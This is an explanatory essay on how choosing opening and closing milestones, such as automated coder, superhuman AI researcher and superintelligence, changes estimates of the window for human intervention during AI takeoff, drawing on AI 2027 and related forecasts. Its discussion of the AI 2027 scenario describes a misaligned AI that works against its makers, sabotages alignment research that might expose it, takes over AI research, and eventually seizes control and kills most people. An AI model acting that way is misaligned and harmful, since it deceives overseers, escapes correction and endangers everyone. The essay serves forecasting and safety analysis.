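# Choosing start and end milestones when measuring the window for human intervention in AI takeoff

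## What the window is and how one scenario gives it many lengths

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability in some key respect to far beyond human ability. Forecasters who expect a quick takeoff mostly expect it to come from AI systems taking over more and more of the work of building better AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the next. The intervention window is the time between an opening and a closing milestone when people could still change how takeoff turns out, for example by pausing development or withdrawing a system they no longer trust.

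Anyone who wants to put a number on the window has to pick those two milestones and then subtract:

length of window = date of closing milestone − date of opening milestone

The length of the window is the time between a start event and an end event, but no fact about AI settles which two events to use. The window might start when AI takes over the coding at a leading company, or months later, when the public finds out. It might end when AI beats the best humans at everything, or only when AI openly takes power. Two forecasters who agree on when every event will happen can therefore still publish windows that differ by years.

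### How authors have set the bounds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from when a system was roughly human-level to when it was strongly superintelligent, meaning vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasted minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He also considered how much time people would have to intervene. Over decades, he thought, governments could react and engineers could test stronger systems step by step, whereas a takeoff of hours would leave people very little time to do anything.

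Other writers have used "takeoff" for different intervals. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* surveys their definitions. Barnett compiled it out of frustration that people would argue for "slow" or "fast" takeoff and then, when asked to define the terms, describe something quite different from what their listeners had assumed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff by economic growth. It is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. His test doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence. A takeoff that Christiano would call slow could be over within ten years, and Bostrom would call it moderate.

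Tobias Baumann, another writer in the survey, objected to using any threshold, because AI will probably pass humans in some fields long before others. He preferred to track how quickly autonomous AI systems increase their share of economic activity. Some critics of Bostrom would rather measure takeoff by how much AI safety work can be done during it than by elapsed time, though they grant that this is harder to measure.

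Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, found that much of the apparent disagreement between forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from different definitions and different targets. For example, they cite a survey of AI experts in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later, in 2116. But they also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often still disagree about timelines.

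### The ladder of capability milestones

"Roughly human-level" is too vague to assign a date to, so forecasters have tried to replace it with milestones that someone could in principle check. The most widely used set comes from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might go from clumsy assistants in 2025 to superintelligence within three years. The original scenario had four milestones, and the group has since added two. The six run roughly from narrow to broad abilities and from good to overwhelming performance.

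The lowest milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers may still be useful at that stage, but the company could manage without them.

A superhuman coder (SC) is a harder milestone than an AC. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, requires that the company be able to run, with 5% of its computing budget, 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each doing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that means 30,000 agents with the combined output of 900,000 top coders. The definition is easy to misread. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview,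 the host Daniel Filan at first thought AC was the harder milestone, reasoning that an AI that needs 30 copies to match a human team must be weaker. Lifland explained that the copies and the speed apply to the human coders the AI has to match. An AC workforce has to match the company's actual coders, while an SC workforce has to match 30 copies of each of those coders, all working 30 times faster.

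Unlike either of these AIs, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) needs to know which experiments are worth running. It can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, again 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies, so AI research no longer needs people. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow that the first SC might already be a SAR, if coding is the last skill that AI masters. A window from SC to SAR would then have no length.

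The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) improves on the SAR in quality, from matching the best human researcher's skill to vastly exceeding it. Kokotajlo and Lifland define "vastly" using the gap between the company's median researcher and its best one. The gap between the best researcher and a SIAR must be twice as large, measured on a logarithmic scale. So if the best researcher's work is worth ten times the median researcher's, a SIAR's work must be worth a hundred times the best researcher's.

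These milestones concern only AI research, so a SIAR could in principle be a mediocre lawyer. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is broader: it is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland uses it as a precise stand-in for AGI. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must be much better than those experts across the same range of tasks, by the same doubled margin that separates a SIAR from the best human researcher.

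### Uplift and research taste

Between the milestones, forecasters track progress by uplift, which is how many times faster work goes with AI than without it. If a company does in one week with AI what would take five weeks without it, the uplift is 5. Uplift depends heavily on which work it covers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an SC would speed up the writing of code about 100-fold, but they put the resulting AI R&D uplift, which covers all progress in AI software, at only about 5. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss what the results mean and decide what to try next, and faster coding does little to speed up those tasks.

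Research taste, the skill that coding leaves out, is the ability to choose good experiments and interpret them well. It includes large choices, such as the direction of a whole research programme. Lifland treats taste as a multiplier on computing power, so a researcher with five times better taste learns five times as much from the same experiments. He therefore expects any very fast takeoff to come mostly from taste. Even unlimited coding labour would soon run short of experiments worth coding. Taste is also harder to train into an AI than coding, because code can be checked with tests, while it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good one.

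The gap between SC and SAR is largely a gap in taste, and *AI 2027* follows it closely. In January 2027, the leading AI in the story is nearly as good as the top human experts at engineering experiments, but its taste only matches that of a researcher at the 25th percentile of its company. AI R&D uplift is then about 3. It reaches 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. These figures exclude the growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress. The AIs in the story do not speed up that growth, so an uplift of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

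### One story, many windows

A scenario shows clearly how the choice of milestones affects the window's length, because every event in it has one fixed date. A forecast gives each milestone a range of possible dates, which makes it hard to tell whether two windows differ in length because of their milestones or because of the uncertainty.

The events all happen at or around OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. In March 2027 it has an SC. In May the President sees an early version of the system in a briefing, while most of the world knows nothing about it. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller, cheaper model to the public. It reaches SAR in August. The new system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning its goals are not those its makers intended. In September the company's safety researchers circulate a memo with evidence that it is working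 against them.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits and demand a pause. A joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, and here the scenario splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and at least some humans stay in charge. In the "race" ending, which supplies the dates below, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

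OpenBrain then reaches SIAR in November 2027 and ASI in December. The scenario later describes that December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Nobody in the story notices. The economy is booming and politics has grown friendlier. AI-run factories multiply through 2028 and 2029, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Lifland told AXRP that the point of no return, after which people can no longer significantly reduce the risk, came "in late 2027 or end of 2027", more than two years before the killing.

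The authors did not present these dates as their central forecast. When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Their separate takeoff forecast assumes an SC in March 2027 and has a median of April 2028 for ASI, four months later than in the story. Lifland said that the forecast did inform the spacing of the milestones, but that the team made few changes because moving the story by a year, or making its takeoff twice as slow, would have required so much rewriting. He also admitted that they had tried to avoid a plot that was too normal. If each month has a 3% chance of some wild event, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one.

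Subtracting the start milestone's date from the end milestone's date gives the length of each window. The story dates most events only to the month, so each length could be off by up to a month.

| Opening milestone | Closing milestone | Dates in the race ending | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | SAR | March to August 2027 | 5 months |
| SAR | ASI | August to December 2027 | 4 months |
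| SC | ASI | March to December 2027 | 9 months |
| SC | Point of no return | March to December 2027 at the latest | 9 months at most |
| Company announces AGI | Point of no return | July to December 2027 at the latest | 5 months at most |
| Leak to the press | Point of no return | October to December 2027 at the latest | About 2 months at most |
| Leak to the press | Takeover | October 2027 to mid-2030 | About 2 years 8 months |
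| SC | Takeover | March 2027 to mid-2030 | A little over 3 years |

Every row describes the same scenario, with the same AI, the same committee votes and the same deaths in 2030. Yet the longest window is nearly twenty times the shortest. Bostrom's terms don't distinguish between these lengths, because two months and three years both count as moderate.

Some of these figures depend on how the scenario is read. The five months from SC to SAR come from the milestone table in *AI 2027*, which puts SAR in August, but the chapter that introduces Agent-4 as the superhuman AI researcher is the one for September. A reader who goes by the chapter headings would count six months. The original text, which Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the count of five, since it mentions "the 5 month gap depicted in our scenario". The date when the public found out is also open to interpretation.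 Anyone who followed the news in July knew that OpenBrain claimed to have AGI, but people did not learn until October that the company had a much stronger system and evidence that it could not trust it. The public had five months or two, depending on which of these counts as public knowledge.

The two nine-month rows match only because ASI and the point of no return both fall in December. In this scenario, humans lose control at about the time AI surpasses them at everything. If people could still shut the AI down for a year after it reached ASI, the window ending at the point of no return would be a year longer than the one ending at ASI. Someone who quotes "nine months" from *AI 2027* without naming the closing milestone leaves it unclear whether they mean the time until ASI or the time until the point of no return.

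The three-year window is the most misleading. More than two years of it come after the point of no return, when, by the authors' own account, people could do almost nothing to intervene. It also ends on the date the authors thought about least. When Filan asked why a superintelligence would wait until 2030, Lifland answered that the AI would lose little by waiting and could make sure its factories and power plants can run without humans. He added that the team did not feel strongly about the exact number. Moving the takeover to 2029 or 2033 would have shortened or lengthened the window in the last row by years without changing the characters' chance of preventing it.

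An old objection to measuring the window in calendar time is that AI can fit far more research into the same number of months. The shortest window, the two months after the leak, shows why this matters. By September 2027 the AIs at OpenBrain are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so those two months hold more than eight years of software research at the unaided human pace. Subpoenas, summits and committee votes don't speed up, so a legislature still has only two months to act. A safety team might hope to do better, because AI could do years of alignment research for it in that time. In the story, though, the AI that would do this research is Agent-4, the system under suspicion, which is already sabotaging the part of the work that might expose it.

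## From automated coding to superhuman research and superintelligence

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff between capability milestones inside the leading AI company. Its window opens when AI can do all of the company's coding and closes at a higher milestone (SAR, SIAR, TED-AI or ASI). Neither date depends on what governments or the public know.

### Why open the window at automated coding

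The main reason to start there is that AI's feedback on AI research grows much stronger. As long as people write some of the code, they limit how fast the company can run experiments. Once AI writes all of it, the pace depends mostly on research taste, and an AI with better taste helps build a successor with even better taste. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides takeoff into stages at AC, when people are no longer needed for coding, and SAR, when they are no longer needed for the rest of the research. Its equations stay the same throughout, but new dynamics appear after each milestone.

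The other reason is that forecasters can model these milestones. People who work at AI companies can at least guess how much faster their research would go if every colleague were as good as the best one, and forecasters can build on those guesses. It is much harder to estimate how long a legislature would take to respond to a leaked memo.

How far the milestones can be modelled is open to dispute. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a rival model with 8 parameters. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and warns that complex models can be prone to overfitting and more sensitive to their assumptions. One parameter governs whether the length of the tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing it could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

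That is a 21-year swing in the date when the window opens. It has less effect on how long the window stays open, because the AI Futures Model uses task length only to date AC. After that, the results depend on taste and the efficiency of automated coding, which are even harder to measure than task length. When AI Futures Project released the model, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, called it the best available but added that he trusted it less on takeoff speeds than on timelines.

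### How the April 2025 forecast works

The takeoff forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* is simpler, and a reader can redo most of it by hand. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company that has just built an SC but whose researchers may not use it to speed up their work. They estimate how many years those researchers would need to build a SAR with the same colleagues and chips as before. They make the same "human-only" estimate for each step from one milestone to the next. Then they estimate the uplift that each milestone would bring, and use it to convert human-only years into calendar time.

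| Step | Human-only years, median (80% interval) | Uplift at start and end of step | Calendar time, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 (1.5 to 10), but a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Take the first step. If uplift stayed at 5 all the way, four years of human work would take 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 years. If it were 25 from the start, the work would take 0.16 years. The true figure lies between the two, because uplift rises as the AI improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially, which means that uplift grows by the same percentage with each equal slice of the work. Adding up the time for all the slices gives:

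calendar time = human-only years × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln(25/5) = 4 × 0.16 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.4 years

The average uplift over the step is about 10. The forecast's published median is 0.3 years rather than 0.4 because it includes a 15% chance that the step takes no time at all. Those cases lower the overall median to about 3.4 human-only years, which take about 0.34 years, or four months, at an average uplift of 10. The same formula converts 19 years to 0.30 and 95 years to 0.16, which matches the medians from the forecast's simulation.

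The takeoff is fast because the average uplift grows faster than the amount of work. Each step needs about five times as much human work as the one before, but the uplift rises from about 10 to 64 to almost 600, so 95 years of human research fit into two months. If the work grew faster than the uplift, each step would take longer than the last.

### Where the numbers come from

The estimate of four human-only years from SC to SAR combines four cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland give 15% to the case where the first SC is already a SAR or very close to one. They give 25% to the case where the AI only needs new training environments, which would take people about two years to build and need no more computing power than the old ones. They give 30% to the case where the new environments need much more computing power, so researchers would first have to find more efficient algorithms, and 30% to the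 case where the gap is a scientific problem, such as learning from far less data. They guess that each of the last two cases would take about five years, because game-playing AI overcame several such barriers within a decade.

The 19 years from SAR to SIAR come from a formula for diminishing returns. The field will have done about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matches the company's median researcher. Reaching SAR takes another five years' worth, which increases the total by half, from 10 to 15. A SIAR is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the total must grow by half twice more, to about 34, which requires 19 more years' worth of research.

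The result depends heavily on the earlier step taking five years. If it took ten, the stock would double from 10 to 20 and then have to double twice more, to 80, so the step to SIAR would take 60 years instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the earlier step is 1 to 25 years. The formula widens this 25-fold range to more than 160-fold, from 2.3 to 380 years. They use much the same formula for the step to ASI, but add uncertainty about the size of the jump. The top of that interval is a million years, which they think is probably too high.

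The evidence for the uplifts is thinner. For the SC, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply several guessed speedups, such as 1.5 to 3 times for concentrating chips on the most valuable project and 1.2 to 2 times for wasting fewer chips on buggy experiments. The product is 5.8, which they round down to 5. When they extend the same method to the SAR, they get 417, which they reject because it felt too high. Two other methods give 26 and 24, and they settle on 25. If 417 were right, the four years of work from SC to SAR would take about two months instead of five.

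The agreement between 26 and 24 is less reassuring than it looks, because both methods include a factor of 2.5 for raising every researcher to the level of the best, taken from the same survey of eight of the authors' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The eight estimated that a company made up of its best people would do research 6.25 times as fast as one made up of its median people, with taste accounting for a factor of 3.25. The uplift of 250 for a SIAR is the square of 3.25, about 10, multiplied by 25. The uplift of 2,000 for ASI builds on the 250. Three of the four uplifts therefore depend on eight people's answers to hypothetical questions. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because the evidence is too scarce to extrapolate from.

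### Three closing milestones and three windows

The forecast assumes that the SC arrives in March 2027, as in *AI 2027*. The length of the window then depends on which milestone is chosen as its end.

| Closing milestone | Median date | Window from SC | 80% interval for the date | 80% interval for the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | July 2027 | 4 months | March 2027 to March 2028 | 0 to 12 months |
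| SIAR | November 2027 | 8 months | May 2027 to 2034 | 2 months to about 7 years |
| ASI | April 2028 | 13 months | June 2027 to after 2100 | 3 months to more than 70 years |

Moving the closing milestone from SAR to ASI roughly triples the median window, from 4 months to 13. The medians for the three steps add up to nine months, not 13, because medians of lopsided distributions don't add. The early end of the range hardly changes, since ASI could arrive as soon as three months after the SC, but the late end moves from one year to beyond the end of the century.

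Part of this long tail comes from the assumption that the company gets no new chips. If better software stops producing much better AI somewhere between SAR and ASI, progress in the forecast nearly stops, whereas a real company would keep buying hardware. The assumption distorts the shorter windows less, because a company can't expand its data centres much in four months.

Professional forecasters expected the same steps to take longer. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked four forecasters from the company FutureSearch, and the forecasters' combined median put SAR seven months after the SC, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of four months. For the step from SAR to SIAR, three of the forecasters gave a combined median of one year, more than three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure.

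Critics of the forecast doubt that uplift can reach 25 or 250. Some invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. They argue that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that this limit holds only if researchers keep running the same experiments. Even if carrying out experiments took half of researchers' time and AI did nothing to shorten it, an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research, because each experiment would teach the company more.

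That answer holds only if taste can improve far beyond that of the best humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it can improve at least a thousandfold, mainly because they see no sign of diminishing returns among the best human researchers. Erdil and Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, expect research to run short of chips and data much sooner, so a software-driven takeoff would stall before AI became even ten times more efficient. If they are right, the window from SC to SAR might still be short, but the window to ASI could last many years.

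### The AI Futures Model and its slower takeoff

In December 2025, the group replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which simulates coding and research taste separately and lets the company's supply of chips grow. It also lowers two milestones. The window now usually starts at AC instead of SC, and a SAR has to match only the company's best researchers, not 30 copies of each working 30 times faster.

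Whether takeoff speeds up or fizzles in the model depends mostly on two quantities, which Eli Lifland, one of its developers, explained on the AXRP podcast. M is how much a software improvement raises research effort by giving the AI better taste. Beta is how much the company's accumulated research has to grow to yield the next improvement of the same size. If M is larger than beta, each improvement comes faster than the last, even with no new chips.

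With the median values in December 2025, M was smaller than beta. Software that was ten times more efficient would raise research effort about 1.8-fold, but the next tenfold gain would require about 2.1 times as much accumulated research. If only taste were improving, each doubling of uplift would therefore take 20% longer than the one before. In the April forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. New chips and better coding also speed up takeoff in the new model, and in 38% of its simulations takeoff from SC to ASI is still as fast as the old median. Very slow takeoffs also became rarer, because new chips keep arriving even when software progress stalls.

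Lifland then adjusted the model's output by hand. With his parameters, the model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from AC to ASI in less than a year, which he raised to 30%, and a 43% chance that it would take less than three years, which he raised to 60%. He did this mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to speed up than software, but he thought a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference.

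The larger adjustment moves the median window from more than three years to less than three, because it raises the share of takeoffs shorter than three years from 43% to 60%. Lifland told AXRP that his median was two years from AC to ASI and about 1.25 years from AC to TED-AI. The two-year figure reflects his judgement about what the model leaves out as much as the model itself. He put his 80th percentile for AC to ASI at about ten years, possibly a little more, which leaves roughly a one-in-five chance of a window of a decade or longer. He found these slow takeoffs plausible but less urgent, since people would have time to deal with them later.

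AXRP published the interview in August 2026 but recorded it months earlier. In it, Lifland still gives 2032 as his median for AC, although AI Futures Project had reported in the spring that he had moved it to mid-2030. His two medians for the length of the window are therefore from early 2026 or before.

### What changed in 2026

The next revision lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs. A better algorithm improves a company's AI only after the company has trained a model with it, and the December version had ignored this delay. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accounted for the delay by simulating the leading company's training runs. They published the update in August, together with new methods that use coding uplift and company revenue, instead of task length, to estimate when AC will arrive.

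Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, thought the model gave too much weight to both very slow and very fast takeoffs. He expected AI to speed up chip production, which would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. He therefore capped the time from AC to TED-AI in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. He also suspected that real research involves delays the model leaves out, so he set a six-month minimum for takeoff in a quarter of the simulations. Lifland again shortened the model's takeoffs to account for hardware and the wider economy.

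Since August, AI Futures Project's forecasters have all given dates for AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some had assumed that nobody would slow AI down, and others hadn't thought much about it. The two years from AC to ASI are therefore how long the intervention window would last if nobody intervened. If a government cut the supply of chips six months into that window, it would stay open longer.

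In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, so the window for human intervention would start later and last longer. By July, with more data, they had raised the figure to about 75%.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance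 to a speedup that large by November. The group acknowledged that the claim that forecasters can model these milestones had failed an early test, and listed several hypotheses about what had gone wrong without settling on one.

The update's forecasters all now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Their probabilities that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. No SAR existed when they wrote, so if TED-AI arrives before 2028, less than 14 months will separate the two. Simulations that matched the new speedup gave a median date of February 2027 for a SAR, a simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and other simple methods gave dates as late as mid-2028.

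The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought this went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at slightly under 50%. Assuming no attempt to slow down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had come close to one by the end of 2028. But he agreed that the steps after a SAR would be quick, because a company could use it to build better AI.

Research taste is still the weak point in all these estimates. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that hardly anyone had publicly studied how fast AI acquires it. By August there was a little evidence. According to AI Futures Project, preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks where the right answer can be checked. The aspects of taste that are hard to check may improve more slowly.

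*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a variant of the model that splits taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will hold at full scale, which a company can check by trying it. The second is judging whether the measured gain reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the variant predicts TED-AI in June 2027. If the second skill improves at a sixth of that speed, the prediction moves to February 2029, 20 months later. Coding is easy to check, so most of that delay would probably fall after AC, inside the window.

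### Where to close it

The argument for closing the window at SAR is that people then stop contributing to AI research, because AI designs and trains its own successors. Until then, the company needs human researchers, who can notice when something is wrong and refuse to continue. Lifland told AXRP that the misaligned AI in *AI 2027* secures its position by taking over the whole research process, which lets it give the next generation its own goals. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause before they reach a SAR because, they say, companies are not on track to align one, and letting a misaligned SAR improve itself would put humanity in an extremely bad position.

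But people also own the chips, decide what to deploy and make the laws, and they don't lose these powers as soon as human researchers become unnecessary. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes on Agent-4's future about two months after SAR, and a different vote leads to the ending where at least some humans stay in charge. In that scenario, then, people can evidently still change the outcome after SAR.

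Control of the chips may be the most useful of these powers. In the April 2025 forecast, a SAR workforce supplies at least 900 times as much labour as the company's human researchers, yet Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to speed up research only about 25-fold. Much of the difference comes from waiting for experiments, which need computing power. Taking away half of the chips would therefore slow the research even if no human still understood it. The August version of the AI Futures Model can simulate such policies, a feature that would make little sense if people had no influence left after SAR.

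These powers are only useful if someone uses them in time. At an uplift of 25, the AI does about two years of software research at the human pace while a committee deliberates for a month. The committee would also depend on the AI, or on staff who no longer follow its work in detail, to learn whether there was a problem. And a pause at one company may not be enough. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. So the window stays open after SAR, but people lose their best means of finding out what the AI is doing and are left mostly with the power to stop it.

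The April forecast also gives a 15% chance that the window from SC to SAR has zero length. Kokotajlo and Lifland take this possibility seriously because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. Things that are easy for humans have often been difficult for machines, and vice versa. An AI trained to code might also pick up research taste. Or great engineers and great scientists might share the habits that matter, such as noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know.

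In that case, someone who planned to start work at SC and finish before SAR would have no time at all. But people might still have seen SAR coming. If coding is the last research skill that AI masters, then its research taste was already superhuman before SC arrived, and the company's researchers would have had reason to notice. The measured window is zero because it starts at SC, which in this case arrives too late to give any warning.

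TED-AI is a better end milestone than SAR for anyone worried about what AI could do outside the laboratory. A SAR might be hopeless at law, diplomacy or military planning, so people with those skills could still outmanoeuvre it, whereas a TED-AI would have no such gaps. The AI Futures Model's test for TED-AI is whether the AI, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. But the model only simulates progress in AI research, and its developers describe their conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. The three months of preparation are also a large part of a window that might last only five or fifteen months, and the measured window can end before the AI has taken over any jobs.

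Ending the window at ASI gives the longest estimate of the time people have to intervene. Hardly anyone would argue that humans could still outwit an AI that is much better than the best of them at virtually everything, so ASI is a reasonable outer limit for any intervention that requires people to win against an unwilling AI. But such interventions would probably stop working earlier. Nothing about human control changes at exactly the doubled margin that defines ASI, and an AI that is only slightly better than the top experts but runs in hundreds of thousands of copies might already be impossible to stop.

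ASI is also the milestone whose date is hardest to estimate. In the April forecast, the last step, from SIAR to ASI, has a median length of two months, but its 80% interval runs from a few days to more than a century. Ending the window at ASI instead of SIAR makes it five months longer by the median dates but decades longer on average, and nearly all of the average increase comes from simulations in which takeoff has stalled.

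## Opening the window at partial automation of AI research

Every window in the AI Futures Project's forecasts opens when AI can do all of a company's coding. By then AI has been doing part of the work for years, and progress may already be much faster. Partial research automation is the stage when AI does a substantial share of AI research but still needs people for the rest. Opening the window at this stage makes it longer, often by more than a year, and means it may already be open.

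### The case for an earlier start

METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. It compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

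Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply well to messier work. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If METR is right, a window that opens at AC leaves out a period in which AI is already speeding up AI research.

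During that period, the research still depends on people. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, quotes Anthropic's statement from April that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". This dependence on people may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Anthropic's model Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. While people still make many of these choices, they can notice when an AI's work looks wrong, and a company that switched off its AIs could continue its research more slowly.

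The AIs that speed up AI research can also work on safety. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried this early in 2026 by having teams of AI agents work on small safety projects. He reports in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) that the agents completed parts of relatively straightforward projects that would have taken an unaided person between a day and a few weeks. An earlier model had often skipped large parts of its task. By the time he wrote, the biggest obstacle was that the agents had poor judgement and made bad choices or mistook bad work for good. He often compensated by having them work much more thoroughly than a person would. He expected AI to be able to do many weeks of well-specified safety research soon.

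### Davidson's estimates from 2023

Forecasters were measuring takeoff from partial automation well before *AI 2027*. In 2023, Tom Davidson of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy measured it from AI that could readily do 20% of the world economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily do 100%. He also gave estimates for a second window covering only cognitive tasks in AI R&D.

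| Chance that the window is shorter than | 20% to 100% of tasks in the economy | 20% to 100% of tasks in AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Davidson's median estimate for the time from 20% to 100% automation was three years for the economy. For AI R&D, it was between three and ten years, or about five and a half if one interpolates on a logarithmic scale. The two windows differ only in the set of tasks being automated.

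The R&D window is longer because AI gets good at AI research before it gets good at most other jobs. Davidson guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already have automated 20% to 40% of AI R&D and sped up that research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The R&D window therefore opens earlier, with weaker AI, and includes a slow early period that the economy window leaves out because it opens when AI is already speeding up its own development.

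The R&D window also can't close later than the economy window, since the economy's cognitive tasks include those of AI research. Closing earlier would by itself make the R&D window shorter, but Davidson's figures imply that opening earlier affects its length much more.

He stressed that his probabilities were in flux and not robust. They also depended on how much computation he thought it would take to train an AI that could do every task. His median estimate was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. If it had been about 10^31, he wrote, he would have given the economy window a 40% chance of lasting less than a year and a 70% chance of lasting less than three. Those chances are 15 and 20 percentage points higher than his original figures, and the switch to AI R&D lowers the original figures by the same amounts.

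Davidson was also counting tasks that AI could readily do, whether or not anyone was using it for them. This makes a large difference for the whole economy, because he thought AI might need only about three years to become capable of everything, but that people would take about ten to deploy it across nearly all of the economy. He expected a much smaller delay within AI R&D, because regulation would probably restrict AI less there and AI companies would have more incentive to use it.

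### Cotra's crunch time

In an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy and now at METR, described a critical period she calls "crunch time". It starts when AI has fully or almost fully automated R&D at the leading company, and it ends with superintelligence that nobody can control. She said it might last 12 months by default, and elsewhere in the interview she mentioned six and 18 months.

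Her opening milestone comes well after partial automation and is closer to SAR than to AC, so her 12 months are not a shorter estimate of Davidson's window. They are better compared with the nine months between the median dates for SAR and ASI in Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 forecast. But her account of what people should do during crunch time is also an argument for starting to count sooner.

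Cotra wants companies to redirect AI labour from improving AI to protecting people from the next generation of systems. The AIs could work on alignment, find and fix weaknesses in critical software, and help prepare for engineered pandemics. She told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have some version of this idea in their safety plans. The idea depends on a period when AI is strong enough to change safety research but still weak enough to control. That period would have to last at least six months to a year, and people would have to anticipate it.

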